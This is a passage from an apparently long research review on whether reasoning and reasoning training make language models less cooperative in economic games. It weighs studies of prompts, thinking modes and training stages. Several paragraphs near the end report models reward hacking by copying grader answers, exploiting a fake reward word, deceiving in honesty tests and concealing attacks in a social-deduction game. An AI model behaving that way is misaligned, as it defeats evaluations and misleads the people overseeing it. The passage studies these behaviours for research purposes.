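Affonso's near-zero differences may have arisen because the models reasoned in both arms. The visible replies alone yielded 545,691 usable reasoning traces, about two for every three decisions. A model with thinking off could therefore write "they defected last round, so I should protect myself" in its reply before naming an option. For Claude Haiku, the comparison is then between visible reasoning and visible reasoning preceded by a hidden block, which gives little evidence about what Haiku would do if it had to answer immediately.

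Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have been thinking in the standard arm. The model thinks by default in Google's own interface. Affonso reached it through a reseller, OpenRouter, and reports a limit on output length for the standard arm but no setting that turned thinking off. Still, the arms can't have been identical, because thinking raised scores for strategic depth in all three comparisons. These scores come from games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess, where a player has to work out how far ahead the others are thinking. The extra reasoning therefore changed how the models played, but it had little effect on cooperation.

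A more serious problem is that the study's catalogue lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and the Gemini 3 models as not thinking. OpenAI documents GPT-5 Mini and Nano as reasoning models that default to medium effort. Google's Gemini 3 models also think unless a user restricts them, and users can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues likewise treat GPT-5 Mini as a model with a reasoning mode. Turning that mode on raised its average score in their negotiation games from 61.4 to 90.5 out of 100.

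Affonso attributes the falling cooperation of OpenAI's models to changes between generations, but the corrected catalogue shows that the steepest falls for models of the same size came when OpenAI moved to reasoning models. Cooperation fell from 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini to 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1 for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano. Taken alone, these falls would support Li and Shirado. But when Google made the same move, cooperation rose from 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning models are both at the bottom of the corrected ranking and near the top, so the rest of a model's training can outweigh whatever effect reasoning has on cooperation.

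Hakimov and colleagues also found that reasoning can accompany better joint outcomes. Two copies of a model had to divide items they valued differently, arrange objects on two grids to match, or agree on what to keep in a sinking balloon. Reasoning raised the average score from 61.1 to 92.5 for GPT-5 and from 62.6 to 86.6 for Claude 4. Players who fail to agree get nothing, and the score also drops when a model breaks the format rules, so these gains aren't evidence of generosity. They more closely resemble GPT-4's improvement in the coordination games when it first predicted the other player's move.

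One of their comparisons went the other way. Llama-3.3-70B scored 35.7, and a version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 15.1. About a third of that version's traces repeated the same thought at least three times. The two models differed in training as well as in reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether reasoning hurts negotiation or this particular training damaged the model.

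### What a thinking switch holds fixed

Switching thinking on and off within one model avoids the differences between releases that confound a comparison of two models, but the model's response to the switch is also a product of training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the developer puts a control marker in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on both long answers with reasoning in a marked block and short answers with that block left empty. Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned to reason, then learned the short style in a later stage. Turning thinking off therefore selects a second trained style of answering, and the model may have learned different habits in each style. If cooperation changes with the switch, the cause could be the reasoning trace or those habits.

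Turning thinking mode off may not stop a model from reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B mathematics and science problems with thinking off and found words such as "wait" and "hmm" in its visible answers. On a set of competition problems, these answers averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for an older Qwen model without a thinking mode. Another language model then judged answers from three Qwen3 models and found reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of those written with thinking off.

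Those percentages probably overstate the problem for economic games. Wang and colleagues' example prompt includes the instruction "reason step by step", and almost any model will write out steps when told to. In Li and Shirado's prompts, the model only has to choose an option, so a model with thinking off may well reply in two words. The length of the replies would show whether this happened.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative, because they built the models themselves. From the same base, they trained one model only on long reasoning answers, one only on short answers, and one on a mixture. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the model trained only on short answers wrote 430 tokens on average and got 53 per cent right. The mixed model, with thinking off, wrote 2,971 tokens and got 77 per cent right. Both were supposed to answer directly, so learning to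 reason had changed how the mixed model answered even when it was told not to reason. On harder competition problems, the mixed model's answers were much shorter and contained almost no leaked reasoning words, which suggests that leakage has to be measured on the task in question.

Later work points to the same weakness. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes leakage to the parameters that both modes share and reduces it by giving each mode some parameters of its own. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often went on thinking in the visible answer after developers trained the non-thinking mode further. In one experiment, answers with thinking off became nearly as long as those with thinking on. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that much of the improvement from such training came from the model thinking in the non-thinking mode.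 Two versions of one model can therefore differ in how much they think with thinking "off".

If a model reasons even when its reasoning mode is off, the two conditions become more alike and the measured difference shrinks. This leakage could help explain why Claude's results barely changed between modes in Li and Shirado's study, but it can't explain why Qwen's went from 100 per cent to zero. The reasoning trace remains the most likely cause of Qwen's change. The main alternative is that Qwen learned different habits in the two modes.

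### What training can change without a trace

If the weights matter on their own, there should be some way for training on mathematics or code to affect how a model divides points. The reward is a plausible place to start. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, describe a common form of reasoning training called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the training compares each score *r* with the rest of the group:

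$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two correct (scored 1) and six wrong (scored 0). The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

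Over many thousands of questions, reasoning training teaches a model that a problem with numbers in it has one right answer and that finding it is what counts, without ever mentioning selfishness. A public goods game looks like such a problem, and the textbook answer is to keep the money, because keeping is the dominant strategy. A model that treats the game this way might give that answer even without writing out its reasoning.

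Reasoning training could also weaken generous habits without teaching selfish ones. Before this training, a model has often learned from people's examples and ratings to be agreeable and fair, and rewards for correct mathematics do nothing to maintain those habits. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, but only on the training questions, so the penalty doesn't directly preserve how the model plays a dictator game.

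Zhou and colleagues describe a case where the content of the training is known. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and fine-tuned it on 868 worked solutions to economics problems. Then they trained it with GRPO on 1,800 economics questions, each with one correct answer. The topics included dominated strategies, biases in decision-making and the conditions under which players can sustain an agreement in repeated games. None of the training involved playing against anyone.

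Afterwards, copies of the model played each of ten games against each other 20 times. The share of games ending in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice, rose from 59 to 69 per cent on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct final answers gave the model an "equilibrium prior", a general tendency to avoid dominated moves and look for best responses.

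In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a higher score means less cooperation. An ordinary Qwen model reached this equilibrium in 17 of 20 games and DeepSeek's version in 19. After each stage of economics training, DeepSeek's version reached it in all 20, so the training can account for one game at most. Most of the average improvement came from other games. One of these, the stag hunt, has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so a higher score doesn't show which one the players reached. The results support the idea that training on questions with single answers carries over to strategic play. They provide hardly any evidence that it reduces generosity, because DeepSeek's version almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even before the economics training.

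*Social Priors* (2026) directly tested whether training data can shift generosity by training the same models on either prosocial or antisocial data. One of the models, OLMo, originally sent a stranger $2.30 in a trust game. It sent $3.40 after the prosocial training and $1.10 after the antisocial training. It didn't expect less back after the antisocial training ($13.20, against $12.60), so greater pessimism about the other player can't explain the smaller gift. This training targeted social behaviour, unlike training on mathematics, but the result confirms that a developer who changes the other data between an ordinary and a reasoning model could change generosity unintentionally.

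Reasoning training may also affect what a model believes about the other player. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base, instruction-trained and reasoning-trained checkpoints on false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can track someone's mistaken beliefs. The instruction-trained and reasoning-trained checkpoints both did better than the base models, but the reasoning-trained ones seem to have improved on explicit belief questions at the expense of robustness to changes in wording. A model that makes different predictions about the other player may give them a different amount, even if it values their points as much as before.

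### Following cooperation through training

Released checkpoints let researchers look for the training stage at which cooperation changes. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models at three stages. (Jiayuan Liu also led the study of the same reasoning prompt across seven models.) The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers. The third stage, which the paper calls "aligned", trains it on people's preferences or another reward. Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40. Every checkpoint wrote a rationale before choosing, so the comparison varies the weights but not whether the model writes a trace.

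The table gives the average cooperation rate with 40 visible rounds, taken over four payoff levels in each game.

| Game | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance game | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Most of the drop in cooperation had happened by the end of SFT. In the donation game, where a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit two others, cooperation fell by 40 points during SFT and by only 4 in the third stage. It changed least in the assurance game, where cooperating is the better choice if enough others do the same. Liu and colleagues also found that seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 point for base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after the third stage. The increase from 8 to 11 points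 is too small, and varies too much across model families, to be certain.

Ordinary chat models also go through SFT. If SFT causes most of the fall in generosity, then an ordinary model is not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning training, and two ordinary models with different SFT data could differ as much as a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart. However, SFT data can include written-out reasoning, as they do for some of these families, so we can't tell what a model learned during SFT just from knowing that it went through that stage.

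The base models' high cooperation rates may partly reflect random choice. In the donation game, they cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time even as the benefit of giving fell by more than half. A model choosing at random would cooperate 50 per cent of the time regardless of the payoffs. Some of the apparent loss of generosity after training may therefore come from models starting to take the rules into account. But random choice can't explain the 87 per cent rate in the assurance game, and two of the base models did respond to a longer history. Training also didn't make the models more competitive in every game. In the traveler's dilemma, where higher claims are more cooperative, their average claim rose from about 40 per cent of the available range to 67 per cent after SFT and was 62 per cent after the third stage.

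Only some of this bears on reasoning training in the narrow sense, because the third stage trains on preferences in six of the seven families. The exception is DeepSeekMath-7B, whose last stage is GRPO on mathematics, and one family can't support a general conclusion. The most relevant evidence comes from Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, which Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages. After the stage that trained on people's preferences, reinforcement learning that rewarded following instructions raised average cooperation in single decisions and in repeated games with either history length. Seeing more of the past still reduced cooperation more in all six later checkpoints than in the base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more cooperative, depending on what the developer rewards. A comparison between two finished products, such as GPT-4o and o1 or those that Piedrahita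 and colleagues tested, can't show which rewards produced the difference.

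## Does more reasoning produce more payoff-seeking?

Researchers can avoid comparing different products by varying how much a single model reasons. If writing a trace makes a model keep more for itself, a longer trace might make it keep even more. A steady increase in the amount kept as traces get longer would be good evidence that reasoning is the cause, because the weights stay the same. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence against it, since a short trace might already have the full effect.

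In one experiment, Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less to a common pot than ordinary models did, but that o3-mini's average contribution rose with its effort level.

### Seven agents and two groups

In their game, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how many tokens to put in that group's pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. Each agent also receives another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, agents can spend these on each other. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment subtracts 3. Agents in the other group keep their tokens. If everyone joins the same group and contributes all of their first 20 tokens, each ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends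 with 40.

In the group with sanctions, punishment can make contributing the payoff-maximizing choice. If the group has seven members, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets about 4.6 back, so it would save about 15.4 by keeping them. But if the other six members each respond with one punishment token, the agent loses 18. In the group without sanctions, keeping the tokens always earns more within a single round, unless the agent is the only member and gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes.

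| Model | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer (%) | Chose the group with sanctions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 | 97.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3 | 28.0 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model, including o3-mini at every effort level. Across six changes to the multiplier, the punishments and the endowment, Llama still contributed at least 86 per cent of its tokens and o1-mini at most 50 per cent.

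However, Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model for a verbal justification, so their results don't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The prompt for choosing a group told the model to "reason deeply", and the prompt for contributing asked for "a brief reasoning". Both reply templates put the reasoning before the decision, so Llama wrote out its reasons and then contributed almost everything. In another run, the prompt described the game as a community project and the template put the decision first. Llama's average contribution hardly changed (18.79), so writing its reasons before the number probably made little difference. In the same run, the share of o1-mini's contributions of 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 to 46 per cent.

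The two classes were also not matched by developer, since the ordinary models came from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, while the reasoning models all came from OpenAI. The 13.3-token gap between Llama and o1-mini may therefore partly reflect differences between Meta's and OpenAI's training. GPT-4o contributed 8.3 tokens more than o1-mini but only 1.1 more than o3-mini at high effort, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared.

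### Raising o3-mini's effort

Piedrahita and colleagues ran all three effort levels on the same version of o3-mini, which removes the differences between developers and products.

| Effort | Mean contribution | 5 or fewer (%) | Between 5 and 15 (%) | 15 or more (%) | Chose sanctions (%) | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 7.24 | 92.76 | 0 | 42.9 | 43.71 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 0 | 89.33 | 10.67 | 100 | 41.47 |
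| High | 12.57 | 29.52 | 4.77 | 65.71 | 70.5 | 36.95 |

Whether more reasoning effort made o3-mini more selfish depends on the measure. The mean contribution rises with each increase in effort, but free-riding, which Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer, falls to zero at medium effort and then jumps to almost 30 per cent at high effort. Both measures could rise at high effort because most contributions were either large or small. Of the 105 decisions in the single high-effort run (seven agents in 15 rounds), 69 were contributions of at least 15 tokens, 31 were of 5 or fewer, and only 5 were in between, so very few were close to the mean of 12.57. At low and medium effort, most contributions were moderate, and Piedrahita and colleagues describe the agents as sticking to a fixed amount such as 10 tokens.

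The group choices may explain the split. At high effort, o3-mini agents chose the group without sanctions 31 times, as often as they free-rode. The published totals don't show whether these were the same 31 cases, but o1-preview's numbers also nearly match (55 and 54 out of 105), and it cites the lack of enforcement in its traces as a reason to contribute nothing. If they were the same cases, o3-mini at high effort contributed between 15.7 and 17.8 tokens on average where others could punish it, and almost nothing where they couldn't. That would mean more effort made the model more sensitive to incentives, rather than generally greedier or more generous.

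More effort didn't earn the agents more tokens. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four: the one spent and the three taken away. The average payoff per round is therefore

$$\bar{\pi} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}$$

where *c̄* is the mean contribution and *p̄* is the average number of punishment tokens each agent hands out per round. For GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, the formula gives 48.2 tokens without the last term, and the reported payoff is 48.07. For o3-mini, it implies roughly 0.5 punishment tokens per agent per round at low effort, 1.3 at medium and 2.6 at high. At high effort, the agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They may have been trying to earn more by enforcing contributions, but if so, it went badly.

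These findings all depend on a single run at high effort, and its 105 decisions are not independent because the agents respond to one another. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which tested models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, found that reasoning models tended to give more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Stronger responses to other agents can push a group to an extreme. Suppose agents contribute 10 tokens plus 1.5 times the amount by which last round's average differed from 10. A group that starts at 12 reaches 20 within four rounds, and one that starts at 8 falls to zero. With a factor of 0.5, both groups would return to 10. A second run at high effort could therefore have ended very differently.

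The robustness runs give some idea of how much results can vary between runs. In the four that kept the 20-token endowment, o1-mini's average contribution ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 tokens. It was lowest with the largest multiplier, when players lost the least by contributing, so the changed incentives probably don't explain the whole range. That range is wider than the 3.3-token rise from low to high effort in o3-mini.

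### How the two comparisons can disagree

If the rise is real, it doesn't contradict the difference between classes. Suppose an ordinary model contributes 15 tokens, reasoning training lowers this by 6 whatever the model writes, and each increase in effort adds 1.6. The reasoning-trained model would then contribute 9, 10.6 and 12.2 tokens at the three levels, close to what o3-mini did. It would contribute less than the ordinary model at all three levels, even though more reasoning raised its contribution.

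The same numbers would appear if training had no effect of its own and the reasoning trace had a U-shaped effect. A little extended reasoning might lower contributions from 15 to 9, for example by introducing the free-rider's argument, and further reasoning might raise them again by introducing punishment and future rounds. Results from o3-mini can't distinguish these explanations, because its lowest setting still includes reasoning. Distinguishing them would require a model whose reasoning can be turned off or set to several different levels.

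### Other studies that vary the amount

Few studies vary how much a single model reasons and also measure cooperation, cheating or honesty. The most systematic is the honesty experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which the open models generally became more honest as the required deliberation grew from 1 sentence to 64. Yuan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning-trained model, at low, medium and high effort. Reasoning made it more honest too, but the effort level had a negligible effect. A short reasoning trace may have been enough to produce the gain, or the model may have reasoned a similar amount at each level because the dilemmas were so simple.

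They also tracked the answer within a trace by stopping the model after each sentence, recording which option it favoured, and counting how many sentences in a row it stayed with honesty or deception. They used cases where the direct answer and the reasoned answer differed, with equal numbers changing in each direction. Honest stretches were longer than deceptive ones and tended to lengthen as the trace went on. This method doesn't need a different instruction for each reasoning length, but it still depends on interrupting the model and forcing a choice.

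*Lies We Can See* (2026) shows that reasoning effort can change a model's strategy as well as its success. GPT-5-mini played the impostor in a social-deduction game, trying to kill crewmates without being caught while they completed missions. Raising its reasoning effort to high reduced its win rate from 58 to 21 per cent, or 5 wins in 24 matches. The model's plans show it repeatedly delaying attacks until there would be no witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish. This was more careful concealment, but a researcher who only counted attacks might conclude that more reasoning had made the model less harmful. The result comes from one model, and the study presents it as exploratory.

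There may be no general relationship between the amount of reasoning and payoff-seeking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on tasks designed to find cases where longer reasoning worsens performance. As reasoning grew, performance on the main tasks improved, declined, fluctuated or stayed flat, depending on the model and the task. These tasks measure performance rather than payoff-seeking, but the results give little reason to assume that a trend between two effort levels continues beyond them.

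The measured effect of thinking also depends on how long the models have been trained. In one experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers trained thinking and non-thinking models with a fake reward that the models could exploit by using the word "absolutely". The thinking models exploited it sooner, but both kinds ended up exploiting it almost as much as possible. A comparison early in training would therefore have shown a large effect of thinking that had almost disappeared by the end.

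### Why length is a poor measure of deliberation

A researcher could check whether longer traces end in more selfish choices without changing the effort setting. But models tend to write more when a choice is hard. A model may write a long trace and defect if its partner has sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, but write a short trace and cooperate if its partner has always cooperated. The partner's behaviour would then explain both the trace length and the choice.

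Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, show that the natural length of a reasoning trace can be a misleading guide to the effect of more reasoning. They gave models the same science questions at least 30 times each and measured how much of the error came from inconsistency rather than from repeating the same wrong answer. They then split the attempts at each question by median trace length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were much less consistent in the half with longer traces. When they instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A correlation between natural trace length and selfishness could likewise have the opposite sign from the effect of a larger reasoning budget.

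Difficulty can also make cheating appear to grow with effort. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.9 to 4.1 per cent, and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Across these tasks, more work goes with more cheating because difficulty raises both. Within a single task, however, cheating can take less work than an honest solution. On a log-analysis task that takes about eight tool calls to do honestly, o3 copied the answers in two.

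More extensive searching can raise the cheating rate without making a model any more willing to cheat. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, plant clues that lead to a forbidden shortcut and record separately whether an agent finds the clue and whether it then cheats. If cheating requires finding the clue, then

$$P(\text{cheat}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{find})$$

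An agent that cheats half the time when it finds a clue will cheat in 20 per cent of tasks if it finds 40 per cent of the clues, and in 40 per cent if it finds 80 per cent. Phan and colleagues compared models rather than effort levels. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and acted on a smaller share of those they found. A study of effort would also need to measure how often a model finds clues separately from how often it acts on them before attributing an increase in cheating to greater willingness.

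Even when a researcher sets the amount of reasoning, the unit matters. Li and Shirado measured GPT-4o's reasoning in steps, but five long steps can contain more text than fifteen short ones, and an extra step may introduce a new consideration, such as self-interest. Effort levels are also unevenly spaced. Piedrahita and colleagues paid $1.99 for a run of o3-mini at low effort, $2.41 at medium and $8.39 at high. These costs include the prompts, but they suggest that most of the additional reasoning came between medium and high, whereas more than half of the rise in the mean contribution came between low and medium.

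How a trace is lengthened can also affect the choice. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which a researcher ends a trace early or, when the model tries to stop, adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. "Wait" may suggest to the model that its conclusion so far is wrong, much like the message that asked GPT-4o to consider the outcomes and answer again.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes lengthening one trace from generating several complete traces and combining their answers. Combining answers can change a cooperation rate even if no individual trace changes. If each of a model's traces has a 60 per cent chance of ending in cooperation, a majority vote over five independent traces produces cooperation about 68 per cent of the time. For a model with a 40 per cent chance per trace, the vote produces cooperation only about 32 per cent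 of the time. The same increase in computation would make the first model look more generous and the second more selfish.

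## How much depends on the prompt presenting the choice as a game?

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are standard textbook examples, so a language model was probably trained on many explanations of why a self-interested player keeps the points in a single round. If a prompt names the game or lays out its payoffs, the model may treat the choice as an exercise with a known solution, and a reasoning trace lets it write out that solution before answering.

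Reasoning and wording could then interact. In an invented example, a model cooperates 20 per cent of the time after a trace that contains the textbook argument and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. If a prompt that looks like game theory produces that argument in 80 per cent of traces, the model cooperates 34 per cent of the time. If a story with the same payoffs produces it in 10 per cent, the model cooperates 83 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested only the first prompt would conclude that reasoning makes the model selfish.

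In a repeated version of their public goods game, Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that more rounds would follow, partly because the models might have learned in training that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. The same concern applies to their one-shot games, where the recommended choice in the literature is to keep the points.

### Cues in the prompts

Piedrahita and colleagues name the game in their prompt, which begins "You are participating in a public goods game" and gives the payoff formula. Li and Shirado use weaker cues. They write "You are participating in a game" and describe the rules in ordinary prose without naming the game. But they also state that "preferable strategies" are uncertain, which suggests that the choice is strategic.

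There is some evidence that models use textbook arguments when they free-ride. Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Arguments from equilibrium or rational self-interest appeared in 35.9 per cent of the reasons from models whose cooperation declined over the game, compared with 3.6 per cent of those from models whose cooperation grew.

However, one o1-mini agent quoted at length in the paper didn't start with the textbook answer. In the first round it joined the group with sanctions and contributed 10 of its 20 tokens, to balance its own gain against the group's. It began free-riding in the second round, after other agents punished it and it moved to the group without sanctions. Recognizing a public goods game can't fully explain its free-riding, because the prompt named the game from the start.

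### When the prompt sets the goal

Some prompts also give the model a goal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma prompt with the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your total points over all rounds." Liu and colleagues likewise told the models to maximize their total long-run payoff in the experiments that tested one reasoning prompt across seven models. Neither Li and Shirado nor Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models a goal.

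An instructed goal changes what we can infer from a selfish choice. Suppose a model values each of its own points at 1 and each of another player's points at λ. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, the model loses 100 points by giving and its partner gains 200, so the model should give if λ is above ½. In their public goods game, the model loses 50 points by contributing and the other three players gain 150 in total, so the threshold is ⅓. A model without an instructed goal has to supply its own λ, and its choice is some evidence of that value. An instruction to maximize its own points sets λ to zero, so a model that then keeps everything is following the instruction.

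This suggests another explanation for the large fall in cooperation that Liu and colleagues found when models reasoned about the prisoner's dilemma without seeing past rounds. The reasoning prompt may simply have helped the models follow their instructions. A player who can't see past moves can't reward or punish them, so defecting earned more points however long the game lasted. This explanation fits less well with long visible histories, where mutual defection lowered the models' scores.

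A researcher could distinguish a model's obedience from a preference for its own points by giving the same model different goals. If reasoning makes the model keep more when told to maximize its own points and give more when told to maximize the group's, it is improving the model's obedience. If reasoning makes the model keep more under both instructions, or when the prompt sets no goal, obedience can't explain the change.

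A prompt's wording can also discourage the model from pursuing the goal it was given. A second prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* keeps the payoffs and the instruction to maximize points but drops the game's name and calls defecting "Exploit the other person for personal gain." If a model cooperates here, the moral description has outweighed the instruction. Comparing the two prompts wouldn't isolate the effect of recognizing a game, though, because the second also describes defecting as immoral.

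### The same payoffs under another name

In the best-known precedent, a 2004 study of human players, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that about two-thirds cooperated at first in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", compared with about one-third when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game". *Framing the Game* (2025) cites this study as evidence that context is especially influential in the prisoner's dilemma. The 2004 study is an imperfect parallel for textbook recall, because both names contained the word "Game". Players probably inferred from the name how others would behave.

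In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. They combined four games with five settings, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. GPT-4 always cooperated with a friend in all four games. In the other settings, it mostly cooperated in two games and mostly defected in the other two, including the prisoner's dilemma.

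GPT-4 often justified cooperating with a friend by the value of a long relationship, even though the game's description gave it no reason to expect one. A story can therefore change the stakes a model responds to even when the stated payoffs stay the same. GPT-3.5 often defected even in a game where cooperating was better for the model itself as well as for the pair, so its defections weren't reliable evidence of payoff-seeking. Lorè and Heydari didn't vary reasoning, and they capped replies at 50 tokens for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2, which left little or no room for a reasoning trace.

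*Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) proposes testing whether a model's choices stay the same when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. Its results come from reanalyzing Lorè and Heydari's published rates for the business and friendship settings, so they don't independently confirm the effect.

Framing can affect a model's choices even without a reasoning trace. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models choose how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a common fund. They showed each model a pre-filled number and varied only the sentence that presented it. They told the models not to explain their choices, turned reasoning off for the GPT models, and read each choice from the model's token probabilities. The same model could shift most of its probability to the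 pre-filled number under one wording and almost none under another. In both games, the pre-filled number had less influence when the wording stressed the freedom to choose another. If a researcher changes the wording along with the reasoning condition, even a small edit could therefore produce part of the difference in choices.

### Roles and payoff tables

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in environmental policy scenarios. They separately varied whether the prompt described each role's motives (a persona) and whether it included a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, running each combination of model, scenario and prompt five times.

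In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody tries to prevent it. The models almost never reached that outcome when they had a persona or when they had no payoff table. With a table and no persona, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90 per cent, while Llama and Mistral never did. All the models wrote out their reasoning in every condition, so reasoning about visible payoffs wasn't enough to make any of them follow the payoffs when they had a persona.

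The outcome measure requires all four agents to make the payoff-favoured choice, so it exaggerates how much the personas changed the average agent. If an activist with a persona always campaigned, the rate would be zero even if the other three agents followed their payoffs. The no-persona prompt also told agents to act strategically. That instruction had no such effect without the payoff table, but it may have contributed to the effect when the two were combined.

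Adding a payoff table doesn't always make a model better at pursuing payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, the payoffs favoured environmentally friendly choices. With no persona, Qwen2.5-32B reached a stable outcome in 96.1 per cent of runs without a table, but in only 16.6 per cent with one. If a stable outcome required all four agents to choose correctly, and they did so independently and equally often, each agent's rate of correct choices would have fallen from 99 to 64 per cent. A model that had read the table correctly would have had no reason to choose differently. The table may have led Qwen to expect a conflict between private gain and the common good where there wasn't one, or 16 rows of payoffs may have been too much for it to process.

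### A community project instead of a public goods game

When Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a "community project initiative", o1-mini free-rode less often, but Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. They conclude that the wording didn't significantly alter the models' core behaviour.

That understates the change for o1-mini. Its free-riding rate of 46 per cent with the new wording comes from a single run, but the rate was 67 to 90 per cent in the four single runs with the same 20-token endowment and different payoffs. It chose the group with sanctions about 28 per cent of the time with both wordings, so it apparently contributed more without any greater threat of punishment.

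This is also a weak test of game recognition. The new prompt still explained the payoff calculation and asked for the model's "strategic thinking", so o1-mini could easily have recognized the game. The prompt also encouraged cooperation by telling agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated and by calling the group with sanctions "Accountable", which may have caused some of the fall in free-riding. Both models wrote their reasons in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether the wording would have mattered without written reasons.

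### From a story to a bare table

The largest of these experiments, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Two copies of a model each advise one side. Cobben and colleagues presented every scenario as a story alone, as a story with numerical payoffs, and as a bare payoff table with options called "Action A" and "Action B". They set reasoning to medium for every model that offered that setting.

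The table shows how often both copies cooperated or both defected in the prisoner's dilemmas. The figures for the bare table come from adding the published changes to the story results, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Story: both cooperate (%) | Story: both defect (%) | Bare table: both cooperate (%) | Bare table: both defect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
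| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 21 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 53 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77 | 4 | 0 | 100 |

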